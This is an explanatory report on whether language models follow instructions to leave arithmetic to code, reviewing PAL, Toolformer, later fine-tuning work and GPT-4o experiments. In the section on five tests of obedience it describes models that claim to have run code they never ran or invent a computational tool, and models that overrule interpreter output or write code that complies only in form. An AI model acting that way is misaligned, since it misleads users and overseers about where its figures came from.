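# Do fine-tuned language models obey instructions to leave arithmetic to code?

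## How models do sums, and what counts as obeying the instruction

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large amounts of writing and sell them to answer questions, write software and handle the figures in business documents. When a task requires a calculation, a model can use in-text arithmetic, which means working out the number in the words it writes, without running any program. Or it can use delegation, which means writing code for the calculation, usually in Python, and taking the result from running it. The program that runs the code and returns the output is a code interpreter.

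Developers who build products on these models often use the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, to tell the model to write code instead of doing arithmetic itself. Python multiplies whole numbers of any length exactly, and anyone can read and check the code afterwards. Arithmetic that a model does in text is not guaranteed to be exact. Experiments can test whether models follow the instruction and how further training changes that, but the results depend heavily on what counts as following it.

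### Writing a number one token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model writes numbers the same way, from left to right, and cannot go back to change a digit.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-rithmetic* that OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, with any remainder at the end. For example, 4,817 × 396 is 1,907,532. Without commas, the question contains 481, 7 and 396, and the answer consists of 190, 753 and 2. These groups do not line up by place value, since 481 stands for tens and 396 for ones. The model also has to produce 190 first, although long multiplication gives the leading digits last, after all the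 carrying from the right. A rough estimate is not enough, because 4,800 × 400 gives 1,920,000, which is already wrong in the third digit.

Small models struggle to multiply without written working. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to teach models with two to twelve layers to multiply two four-digit numbers, using standard training. None reached 1% accuracy. Later digits depend on the results of earlier computations, which the models had not learned to store and retrieve.

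A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, supplies the missing storage. Once the partial products 1,445,100, 433,530 and 28,902 are in the text, the model only has to add them. Each step is easier than the whole calculation, but the model can still get any of them wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sets out 62 × 79 as long multiplication. The model gets both partial products right, 558 and 4,340, but adds them to 4,858 instead of 4,898.

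Errors grow with the number of digits because there are more places to make a mistake. Bie and colleagues asked six models to add pairs of numbers without tools, at every length from one digit to 100, and the accuracy of all six fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer. In most mistakes, the model either misaligned the two numbers or carried wrongly where a column came to exactly 9 or 10. These two kinds of error accounted for 92.4% of the mistakes made by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those made by GPT-5.

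Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the carrying mistakes. If each borderline column goes wrong independently with probability *p*, a sum with *n* such columns is correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. At an error rate of 1% per borderline column, 86% of these sums would be correct, and at 5%, 46% would be. The formula fits some language models closely and others less well, several of which err less often near the end of the number. The same logic applies, at least loosely, to a word problem with many steps.

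As numbers get longer, the number of steps grows faster in multiplication than in addition. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, a 2026 benchmark paper, measures the load of a product as its number of digits times its number of non-zero digits, and reports that accuracy falls sharply as this load rises, often approaching zero above 100. The wrong answers also tend to look plausible. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on 16,991 products and found that the wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average, an error too small to catch by checking whether the answer is roughly the right size.

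### How well current models calculate without tools

These failures have declined quickly among the most capable models. In January 2026, Sato told GPT-5.2 to answer with the integer alone (*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, 2026). It got every product up to 126 × 126 right, then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check by the programmer sanand0, gives models five attempts at each of seven products, the largest of them nine digits by nine. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 right. No model had solved the largest product in May 2025, but that run scored the answers against a rounded value, so the comparison is imperfect.

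*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports the most recent figures, from a test of ten language models on 220 problems: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five models with openly available weights scored between 149 and 199, mostly because they ran out of room on the long problems, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 121. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers had the same form as its correct ones, so a reader would have seen no sign in the response that they were wrong.

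Part of the gap between GPT-5.2 in January and these results comes from how much the models could write. Sato allowed only the integer, while Mohsenvand allowed 32,768 tokens. Most leading systems are now reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. On numerical tasks with longer inputs, the highest setting raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0%, using about 21 times as many tokens. On shorter inputs, it lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%.

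Language models can be trained further through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches them to imitate example responses, and reinforcement learning, which scores their own attempts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Ni notes that the standard form of reinforcement learning for mathematics rewards only the final answer. That reward is the same whether the model or an interpreter did the sum.

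4,817 × 396 is an easy problem for the best models of late 2026, but a hard one for many small models that have to answer immediately. In tests by Bolton and colleagues, Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right. A developer who uses a leading model on ordinary figures no longer has to ask for code to get a correct answer, but still has to ask for it so that people can check where the number came from.

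### The delegation loop

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, use the word harness for the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools. They describe a division of labour in which the model proposes a procedure, and the harness executes it and feeds the result into later reasoning. For the multiplication above, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes `print(4817 * 396)`, followed by a marker that ends the code.
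2. The harness detects the marker and pauses generation.
3. The interpreter runs the code and returns 1907532.
4. The harness adds this output to the context, the text that the model reads when it computes the next token.
5. The model continues writing, with the result now in front of it.

In program-aided reasoning, the model turns the problem into a program that produces the answer when run. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model reasons in prose, pauses to run code, and continues from the output, often several times.

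Even when code does the arithmetic, the model still has to write the numbers into the code and copy the result into its answer. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution and found it far more accurate than without. The remaining errors occurred when the model skipped the tool or miscopied its output.

Nothing in the loop stops a model from calculating the product before it writes the code, or from ignoring the output afterwards. The harness only reacts once code appears. If a developer has not connected an interpreter, the loop breaks after the first step. The model then keeps writing and may next write its own prediction of the output.

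### Five tests of obedience

Suppose a model is prompted to calculate 4,817 × 396, with instructions to do no arithmetic itself and to write Python code for every calculation. Each of the invented responses below illustrates one way a model can follow these instructions or fail to.

The loosest test is whether the response contains any code. A response such as "4,817 × 400 is 1,926,800; subtract 19,268 to get 1,907,532" fails it, although the answer is right.

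A stricter test is whether the code computes something that is not already in the text. Suppose the model writes the same sentence, arrives at 1,907,532, and then runs `print(4817 * 396)` to confirm it. This is verification code, because it checks a result the model has already reached. Calculation code produces a result that does not yet appear in the text. Researchers have used a classifier to draw this distinction in work on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

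Code that performs a calculation can still leave most of the arithmetic to the model. Suppose the model writes in prose that 4,817 × 400 is 1,926,800 and that 4,817 × 4 is 19,268, and then runs `print(1926800 - 19268)`. The code produces a new number, but the model did both multiplications, and an error in either would carry through to the result. It therefore makes sense to test separately that the text before the code contains no arithmetic.

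This test is demanding, because models often write out their working even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer and to show no working under any circumstances. The models still gave long answers a third of the time. Under a milder request for the answer alone, 43% of answers to grade-school mathematics problems were long. Of the long answers that a judge model examined, 63% contained a reasoning step, such as a calculation or a deduction.

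A model can also run the calculation in code, as instructed, and then not use the output in its answer. For example, it may run `print(4817 * 396)`, get 1907532, write that this looks too high, redo the multiplication in prose, miss a carry, and report 1,897,532.

Finally, the model should not claim to have run code that it didn't run. A model without an interpreter might write the correct line of code and continue, "Running this gives 1,907,532," when it came up with the number itself. In *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 describes a similar case in which DeepSeek V3 invented a "reliable computational tool" while double-checking a multiplication. This failure is arguably worse than calculating in plain prose, which also disobeys the instruction but does so where the reader can see it.

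A response that contains code complies in form, even if the model did the calculation itself. To comply in substance, the model must have the code do the calculation and then use the result. How much arithmetic the model may do in its text depends on the wording of the instruction. If a developer asks the model to check its work with code, for example, code that verifies an answer the model has already worked out complies. These tests apply only to text that can be read, so when a company hides the chain of thought or shows only a summary, an outsider cannot tell whether the model had already done the sum there.

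### Why neither code nor correct answers measure compliance

Evaluations often report how many responses contain code or how many answers are correct, because both are easy to count. The table applies these two measures to the invented responses and to one more response, in which the model swaps two digits as it writes the code.

| Response to 4,817 × 396 | Contains code | Correct answer | Complies in substance |
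|---|---|---|---|
| Runs `print(4817 * 396)` and reports 1,907,532 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs `print(4871 * 396)` and reports 1,928,916 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Calculates in prose, without code | No | Yes | No |
| Calculates in prose, then checks with code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiplies in prose, subtracts in code | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Runs the code, then reports its own 1,897,532 | Yes | No | No |
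| Writes the code and makes up the output | Yes | Yes | No |

Six of the seven responses contain code and five are correct, but only two comply fully, and one of those two is wrong. A model can leave all the arithmetic to code and still write code that solves the wrong problem, so judging obedience by accuracy excludes some obedient responses and includes some disobedient ones.

Measurements on real models also show that how often a model calls a tool can differ widely from how often it answers correctly. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave models 1,000 products of two to seven factors, with and without a calculator. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, called the calculator every time when required to, but got essentially none of the products right, compared with 17% without it. GPT-5.5 got 99% right without a calculator.

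A correct answer is better evidence of tool use when the numbers are too large for the model to handle in text. Wu and colleagues also asked for the squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved about 1% of these alone and nearly all of them with the calculator, so a correct answer from that model is strong evidence that the calculator produced it. A correct answer from GPT-5.5, which solved 81% unaided, is much weaker evidence, and a correct answer to 4,817 × 396 is almost none. For problems as small as this, an evaluator has to read the response in order, find where the answer, 1,907,532, first appears, and check in the interpreter's log that the code ran.

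## Program-aided language models: worked examples in place of an order

The first researchers who got language models to leave arithmetic to code used worked examples and almost no instructions. In November 2022, two groups published nearly the same method: Gao, Madaan and colleagues in *PAL*, short for program-aided language models, and Chen, Ma and colleagues in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Both groups put a few solved problems in the prompt, with each solution written as a Python program, and the model continued the pattern.

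Both groups worked mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Codex is long obsolete and its scores are only of historical interest, but the experiments are still useful because they separate the model's work from the interpreter's more cleanly than most later experiments do.

### A prompt made of solved problems

Putting examples of a task in the prompt is known as few-shot prompting, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. In the chain-of-thought version, each example has a question, some working in prose and an answer. Take an invented question: a theatre has 36 rows of 24 seats, and 715 seats are sold, so how many are empty? The prose solution would be "36 rows of 24 seats is 864 seats. 864 − 715 = 149. The answer is 149." A PAL example has the same question, followed by a program:

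```python
rows = 36
seats_per_row = 24
seats_sold = 715
total_seats = rows * seats_per_row
answer = total_seats - seats_sold
```

The program names every quantity and sets out every step, but it doesn't contain the numbers 864 or 149. Gao and colleagues deliberately left the final answers out of their examples because the interpreter would compute them. The new question comes at the end of the prompt. The model writes a program for it, and a script runs the program and retrieves the answer.

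This set-up prevents most kinds of disobedience from outside the model. The model writes no prose before the program, so it cannot do the sum there, and it writes nothing after the program has run, so it cannot overrule the result. It could still multiply 36 by 24 itself and write `total_seats = 864` into the program, and GPT-4o wrote code much like this in later tests. The PAL examples discourage this by showing each step as an expression.

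### Who does the arithmetic

Gao and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Its arithmetic is easy, and about half of the numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so they built a second version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. The table gives the percentage of problems that Codex solved.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
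|---|---|---|
| Answer with no working | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| Chain of thought | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| PAL | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| PAL-style program, with the model predicting the output | 23.2 | – |

With small numbers, PAL was 6.4 points ahead of chain of thought. With large ones it was 38 points ahead, because chain of thought lost almost two thirds of its score. To check whether large numbers had also confused the model's reasoning, Gao and colleagues compared its chains of thought on the small-number and large-number versions of a question in 25 cases, and the reasoning was nearly identical in 16. In one problem, a bumper car rink has 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and Codex had to find how many are yellow. It set up the right subtraction but wrote −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607.

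A negative number of cars also shows how artificial GSM-Hard is. Its answer key probably helps PAL a little. For 71% of the problems, Gao and colleagues took a PAL program that had solved the original question, put in the larger number and recorded the output as the correct answer. They checked 25 of these programs by hand and found no errors, but where a question is ambiguous, the key still reflects the program's interpretation.

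For the last row of the table, Gao and colleagues added the final answer after each program in the prompt, so that Codex wrote a program and then predicted its output without an interpreter. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, close to the 19.7% that Codex reached with no working. Codex could often write a correct program but usually failed to predict its output, so most of PAL's correct answers depended on the interpreter.

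The test is harder for the model than chain of thought, because a PAL program contains no intermediate results and the model has to get from the expressions to 149 in one step. The low score shows that Codex had not usually worked out the answer while writing the program, but not that it was unable to do these sums, most of which it got right in prose. In the terms used earlier, PAL programs were calculation code, not verification code. We would learn much less from the same test on a leading model of 2026, which could probably predict the output of five short lines easily.

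Exact arithmetic accounted for only part of the gain. Chen and colleagues kept the chain of thought and used a calculator to correct its equations, which raised Codex's score on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%. Programs raised it to 71.6%. They attribute the difference to the calculator step's rigid method of finding and correcting equations after they are written. The form of the program also mattered. When Gao and colleagues replaced names such as `seats_sold` with single letters, accuracy dropped from 71.8% to 59.0%, below chain of thought. When they reduced each example program to a one-line expression, accuracy dropped to 47.8%. Named steps in a program seem to help the model in some of the same ways as prose in a chain of thought.

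The method also needed a model that could write code. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model for general text, PAL solved 8.6% of GSM8K and chain of thought solved 26.5%. With text-davinci-003, PAL solved 69.8% and chain of thought 65.3%. The conference version of *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) adds that programs gained only 2.8 points with ChatGPT, which was already better at solving these problems in prose.

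The advantage of using programs lasted longer where the numbers were large. Chen and colleagues also tested models on questions about company accounts, which often involve figures in the millions. On FinQA, a set of such questions, GPT-4 got 74.0% right with programs and 58.2% with chain of thought, while on GSM8K the scores were 97.2% and 92.0%.

### An instruction without examples

Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for a program without giving examples, which is much closer to what developers do today. They found that the model could fall back on reasoning in ordinary prose inside comments, the lines of a program that begin with "#" and that Python ignores.

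Chen and colleagues made comments less likely by lowering the model's score for the "#" token by a small fixed amount each time it chose a token, rather than by rewording the instruction. They report that this greatly improved performance. Because the adjustment made one way of disobeying less likely, their results without examples don't measure obedience to an instruction. With the adjustment and no examples, the method solved 57.0% of GSM8K, compared with 71.6% when the prompt contained worked examples.

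*MuSR* (2023), a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, reports a similar result. On its problems about assigning people to tasks, adding one worked example to detailed instructions on how to organise the program improved accuracy. Both results measure accuracy, not how often the model wrote a program.

*PAL* does contain one direct order not to calculate. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many letters are in the word "intriguing", and it got the answer wrong even when told to reason step by step. They then wrote, "You're not good at counting stuff, so don't try", and asked for a program they could run. ChatGPT wrote a few lines of code that gave the right answer. They offered this single conversation to illustrate what programs can do, not to test whether models follow such orders.

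### Toolformer: training on the calls that help prediction

Worked examples take up space in every prompt, and someone has to write them for each kind of task. The alternative was to train the habit into the model. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, did this with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They taught it to insert calls to five tools into its text. One of the tools was a calculator limited to the four basic operations, so this was a simpler form of delegation than writing a program. GPT-J produced its own training data in three steps:

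1. **Sampling.** A prompt with a few human-written examples asks the model to add calls to a piece of web text. Wherever the model gives a high enough probability to starting a call, it writes several candidates.
2. **Execution.** The software runs every candidate and records the result.
3. **Filtering.** The software keeps a call only if the call and its result make the next few words of the original text easier to predict.

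The filter uses the model's prediction loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually follow. For a call at position *i* in a text with tokens *x*, the loss is

L = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | what comes before),

summed over the tokens from position *i* onward. The weights *w* shrink from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth, and are zero after that. L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without the call, or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. A call survives if L⁻ − L⁺ is at least a set threshold.

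Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Of the 1,250 tickets, 450, or 36%, went unsold", and the model proposes the call `Calculator(450 / 1250)` just before "36". The call returns 0.36. If including this result raises the probability of "36" from 5% to 60% and changes nothing else, the loss falls by (ln 0.60 − ln 0.05) / 3, or about 0.83. The call passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1.0. Schick and colleagues were left with 3,680 examples of calculator use at the 0.5 threshold and 994 at 1.0. They note that more than a million documents yield only a few thousand useful examples.

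They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the texts with the surviving calls in place. The fine-tuned model scored 29.4% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, compared with 6.3% when its calls were switched off and 5.2% for the original GPT-J. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model called the calculator on 97.9% of the problems.

The 97.9% rate is partly due to how Schick and colleagues ran the model. Normally, a model that always picks its likeliest token would start a call only when the call marker was that token. They had the model start a call whenever the marker was among the ten likeliest tokens. On two sets of factual questions for which they report both settings, this change raised the share of questions with a call from 40.3% to 98.1% and from 8.5% to 100%. The model's trained tendency to make calls was therefore weaker than the 97.9% suggests, although they don't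 report this comparison for the calculator.

Toolformer was trained on ordinary web pages rather than instructions, and a calculator call was kept if it helped the model predict the text. If GPT-J had already given "36" a probability of 90%, the call could have lowered the loss by no more than 0.04 through that token, so the filter would have removed it. This kind of training teaches a model to use the calculator where it would otherwise go wrong, whereas a developer may want every figure to come from code, including the easy ones. The test prompts also gave the problem without mentioning the calculator. Schick and colleagues report that the decision to call a tool was often sensitive to the exact wording of the input, which suggests that instructions would not control it reliably.

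### Training with instructions in the prompt

Dutta, Sing and colleagues (2023), in *Frugal LMs Trained to Invoke Symbolic Solvers Achieve Parameter-Efficient Arithmetic Reasoning*, came closer to training on an instruction. They placed a set of instructions next to each arithmetic problem and fine-tuned small models to answer with a program, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Without examples in the prompt, the original GPT-J produced no code. After training, it solved 40.1% of SVAMP, compared with 9.45% for the original model given four worked examples. Vicuna, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, improved from 37.5% to 56.65%.

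Dutta and colleagues remark that this fine-tuning in effect gave GPT-J an ability to follow instructions. But since every problem came with instructions to write a program, a model could simply have learned to write programs for word problems regardless of the instructions. Testing this would require the same problems with the instructions removed or reversed. One kind of error suggests that the models did not always follow the instructions in detail. The instructions asked for a comment stating how many variables the problem needed, but the trained Vicuna sometimes left out the number and then wrote faulty code. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model overlooking the instructions and following habits from its original training.

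ToRA (Gou et al., 2023) learned tool-integrated reasoning by imitating example solutions, in which the prose can correct errors in the code. *How Do Humans Write Code?* (Li and He, 2024) lists a 7-billion-parameter ToRA at 72.6% on GSM8K and 44.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. ToRA's training showed only solutions that use code, which raises the same difficulty, because a model that always uses code will appear to obey an instruction to use it.

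MAmmoTH, by Yue and colleagues, also from 2023, was trained on a mix of solutions in prose and solutions in code. A trigger phrase in the prompt asking for a program indicated which kind to write, which the problem itself did not. Of the early models, MAmmoTH was the most clearly trained to delegate in response to words in the prompt. In Li and He's tests, a 7-billion-parameter MAmmoTH built on Meta's CodeLlama solved 44.5% of GSM8K in prose and 58.9% with programs.

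Those scores show that both modes worked, but not how often MAmmoTH wrote a program when prompted with the phrase for one, or whether an instruction in a developer's own words would have had the same effect as the phrase from training. They also don't show how the model would have responded to an instruction about more than format, such as one to do no arithmetic before the code.

### Do programs bring in more errors than they remove?

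PAL does not guarantee that the program states the problem correctly, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Chen and colleagues had already found such errors in 2022, when they examined 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions about financial reports. The program used wrong values in 47% of cases, had the wrong logic in 33%, and had both faults in 15%. They thought the remaining 5% of answers were actually right.

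Li and He go further and argue that writing code makes models misunderstand problems that they understand in prose. They count "code translation errors", in which a model solves a problem by chain of thought but gets it wrong with a program. Averaged over five sets of problems, the rate was 8.33% for the 7-billion-parameter MAmmoTH built on CodeLlama and 6.97% for the one built on Mistral, another open model. Larger models did no better, with 8.2% at 13 billion parameters and 8.7% at 34 billion. The errors were most common in problems phrased like everyday speech. Li and He think models reason better in text because they see far more ordinary text than code in training.

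The count leaves out the problems that the program got right and the prose got wrong. There were more of those, since programs put the CodeLlama version ahead by 14.4 points on GSM8K. Some of the 8% is probably chance, because two attempts in the same format would also disagree on some problems. The finding still shows that delegating to code led to some errors that prose avoided, and those errors matter more as models make fewer arithmetic mistakes for the interpreter to prevent. It doesn't show that these models would have done better without code.

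Li and He addressed the problem by having the model write a full solution in prose and then translate it into a program. For part of the training, they hid the question from the model while it wrote the program, apart from the first four tokens of the text, so that the program had to follow the prose. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if both the prose and the program were correct, 0.6 if only the program was, and 0.3 if only the prose was. Code translation errors fell to 3.96% for CodeLlama and 3.55% for Mistral. Average accuracy over eight sets of problems rose from 59.75% to 66.27% for CodeLlama and from 67.33% to 71.67% for Mistral.

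This remedy is awkward for a developer who has told the model not to do arithmetic. The final answer still comes from the interpreter, and Li and He expect the program to correct any mistakes in the prose. But the prose attempts the whole calculation, so when that attempt succeeds, the program only checks it. A plan without numbers, such as "multiply the rows by the seats in each row, then subtract the seats sold", might keep much of the benefit without breaking the developer's instruction. Li and He trained on complete solutions, so their results don't show whether it would.

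### Chain of thought and PAL in 2026

By 2026, PAL no longer had an advantage over chain of thought on grade-school arithmetic problems with a capable model. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, compared the two methods using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model from Anthropic. The test used 1,000 pairs of problems from GSM-Symbolic, each made up of a GSM8K question and a version with different names and numbers. Chain of thought solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the changed versions, while PAL solved 97.2% and 95.5%. A third method, in which the model writes and runs code one step at a time, solved 96.4% and 95.0%.

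Kutakh was mainly interested in problems that a method solved in their original form but failed after they were changed. There were 18 of these for chain of thought, 31 for PAL and 25 for the step-by-step method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Much of it may come from one confusingly worded question about corn and cannoli. On 11 changed versions of that question, the code methods failed nine times and chain of thought failed twice, which could account for seven of PAL's 13 extra failures. Haiku may also have seen the problems in training, since GSM-Symbolic was public before its training data ended, and Kutakh points out that this would help chain of thought more. The safest reading is that using code made little difference.

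For smaller and older models, code still made up for weak arithmetic. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 open models on GSM-Symbolic and found a significant change in accuracy in only eight. The changed questions contain larger numbers than the originals. Larger numbers were associated with lower accuracy in four of the eight models under the standard prompt and in six under a reworded prose prompt. When the prompt asked for a Python function, the effect was not significant in any of the eight.

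The advantage of writing programs can shrink when the reasoning gets harder. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares the two kinds of prompt on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. On GSM8K, the model scored 81.65% with programs and 79.00% with human-written chain-of-thought examples. On the two versions of GSM-Symbolic that make the problems longer, the gap almost vanished: programs scored 58.62% against 58.54% on one and 32.28% against 32.04% on the other. The model's main difficulty on these longer problems was finding the right steps, which an interpreter cannot do for it.

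In 2026, Kutakh's PAL prompt contained eight worked examples, as it had in 2022. Kutakh also began every response with the line `def solution():`, so Haiku had to continue with code. The comparison therefore measures how well Haiku solves problems with a program once it is already writing one. Neither the 2022 nor the 2026 experiment tested whether a model would write a program because a developer told it to.

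## GPT-4o told to use code: the order obeyed in form

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, tested what the PAL experiments had left open. They recorded when models chose code over text, and then what happened when a plain instruction told them to use code. (Yongchao Chen, who led the study, is not the Chen of *Program of Thoughts Prompting*.)

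The study used 14 tasks, with more than 300 trials of each. Five tasks were mathematical, including multiplication, GSM-Hard and Game 24, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers, usually four, into an expression equal to 24. The rest covered logic, robot planning, counting letters and stacking blocks. Code can in principle solve all 14. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and o1-preview from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the open model Mixtral 8x7B. o1-preview was tested on only five tasks.

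Chen and colleagues compared seven existing ways of steering a model:

- the question alone
- an order to answer in text
- an order to answer in code
- an order to reason first and then write code
- a long prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, joined to the question
- the same AutoGen prompt in the system prompt, the field for a developer's standing instructions
- the question alone, with OpenAI's Code Interpreter connected

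Only the three GPT models had the interpreter. In the other set-ups, a script ran any code in the finished answer, so the model did not see the output before answering.

### Free choice and the errors in the middle

With the code interpreter but no instruction to use it, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code, and got both right. It made its errors on numbers in between, which it still multiplied in text even though they were too long for it to do so reliably. Overall, 84% of its products were correct. It used code for 77% of all products and got every one of those right. It worked out the other 23% in text and got most of them wrong.

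GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code sooner. In the main results, they used it for every product and got them all right. The gap was wider on Game 24, where GPT-4o always answered in text and solved 18% of the puzzles. The other two always used code. GPT-4o-mini solved 62%, and GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest of the three, solved 92%. Chen and colleagues call this inverse scaling, because larger models usually do better. They mention further tests in which GPT-4o used code for Game 24 only once the puzzles became extremely complex.

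### Does overconfidence explain the choice?

Chen and colleagues think that larger models are overconfident in their textual reasoning and so don't use code when they need it. When told to use text, GPT-4o got 38% of the multiplications right, compared with 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 15% for GPT-3.5. A model that can do more in text might well switch to code later, and sometimes too late.

The other tasks fit this account less well. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model used code when it had the interpreter but no instruction.

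| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Game 24 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GSM-Hard | 84 | 0 | 97 |
| Counting and probability | 55 | 0 | 61 |
| Logical deduction | 0 | 100 | 5 |

GPT-4o-mini never used code on GSM-Hard, the word problems with large numbers, and always used it for logical deduction, where the other two models rarely did. This is evidence against the explanation that confidence grows with model size and determines whether a model uses code, since GPT-4o-mini would then fall between the other two.

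One of the remedies that Chen and colleagues tried gives a more direct test of the overconfidence account. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was of solving the problem with code and with text, and then to use the method with the higher score. GPT-4o used code for 81% of the products and 68% of the Game 24 puzzles. GPT-4o-mini used it for 33% and 3%, and GPT-3.5 for 15% and 3%. So when asked openly, the smaller models leaned more towards text, the opposite of what the account predicts. The test isn't decisive, since the prompt told models to start with text if the two scores were close, and a model's stated confidence may have little to do with how it chooses when it isn't asked. Another possibility is that OpenAI's training gave each model different habits with the interpreter, but three models are too few to tell.

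### "Use code to answer the following question"

Chen and colleagues then put that sentence before each question, without connecting the interpreter. They report that the models always followed it on multiplication and Game 24. Across the tasks where they counted code, the share of answers containing code rose from 6.6% to 92.3% for GPT-4o, from 6.0% to 99.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.5% to 98.6% for GPT-3.5.

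GPT-4o failed to follow the order to use code only in Blocksworld, the block-stacking task, where it answered in text 93% of the time. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did not follow the order in 30% of its Game 24 answers and 64% of its Blocksworld answers.

When told to use code, all five models tested on multiplication got every product right, compared with 5% to 38% when they answered in text. The code must therefore have done the calculation, so the models followed the instruction in substance.

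Game 24 went differently. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17 | 15 | 3 |
| Told to use text | 23 | 16 | 4 |
| Told to use code | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| AutoGen prompt joined to the question | 88 | 13 | 91 |
| Interpreter, question alone | 18 | 62 | 92 |
| Interpreter, told to use code | 63 | 83 | 6 |

When told to use code, GPT-4o wrote it for every puzzle, but its success rate fell to 5%, from 23% with text. The same instruction slightly raised GPT-3.5's success rate and slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's. Of the six models, only o1-preview solved most of the puzzles when told to use code. It solved 82%, compared with 69% in text.

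### A program that searches and a program that checks a guess

Chen and colleagues explain the result with two programs that GPT-3.5 wrote for Game 24. The first, written without being told to use code, tries every order of the four numbers and every choice of three operations, with different placements of the brackets, and stops at the first expression that equals 24. Four numbers have 24 orders, three operations can be chosen in 64 ways, and there are five ways to place the brackets, which makes at most 7,680 expressions. A computer can check them all in a fraction of a second, so the model doesn't need to know the answer or have a good guess.

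GPT-3.5 wrote the second program under the order, for the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6. It first tried a few combinations in prose, several of them with wrong arithmetic, and concluded that (6 − 1) × (4 − 3) = 24. Then it wrote a program that did little more than `print((6 - 1) * (4 - 3))`, which gives 5. The solution, 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), is hard to find by trial and error in prose, but a program that searches through the combinations finds it at once.

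The code in the second response runs, but the model had already made the only decision that mattered. This is verification code, in the terms used earlier, but it didn't work as a check because the model had finished its answer before the script ran the program. Chen and colleagues call such programs text-like code.

Seeing the output does not always help. In another example, GPT-4o-mini could use the interpreter and was given the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12. It guessed an expression, ran it, saw that it was wrong and guessed again. One of its guesses was (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which is 25. Multiplying by 1 instead of adding it would have given the target, 24, but the model moved on to a worse guess.

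The evidence for this explanation is a handful of examples, since Chen and colleagues don't count how many programs were text-like, but the success rates support it. A correct search solves every puzzle that has a solution, so GPT-4o must have written very few working searches under the order, when it solved only 5%. The evidence is even clearer for GPT-3.5 with the interpreter, which used code for every puzzle with and without the order, yet its success fell from 92% to 6% when the order was added.

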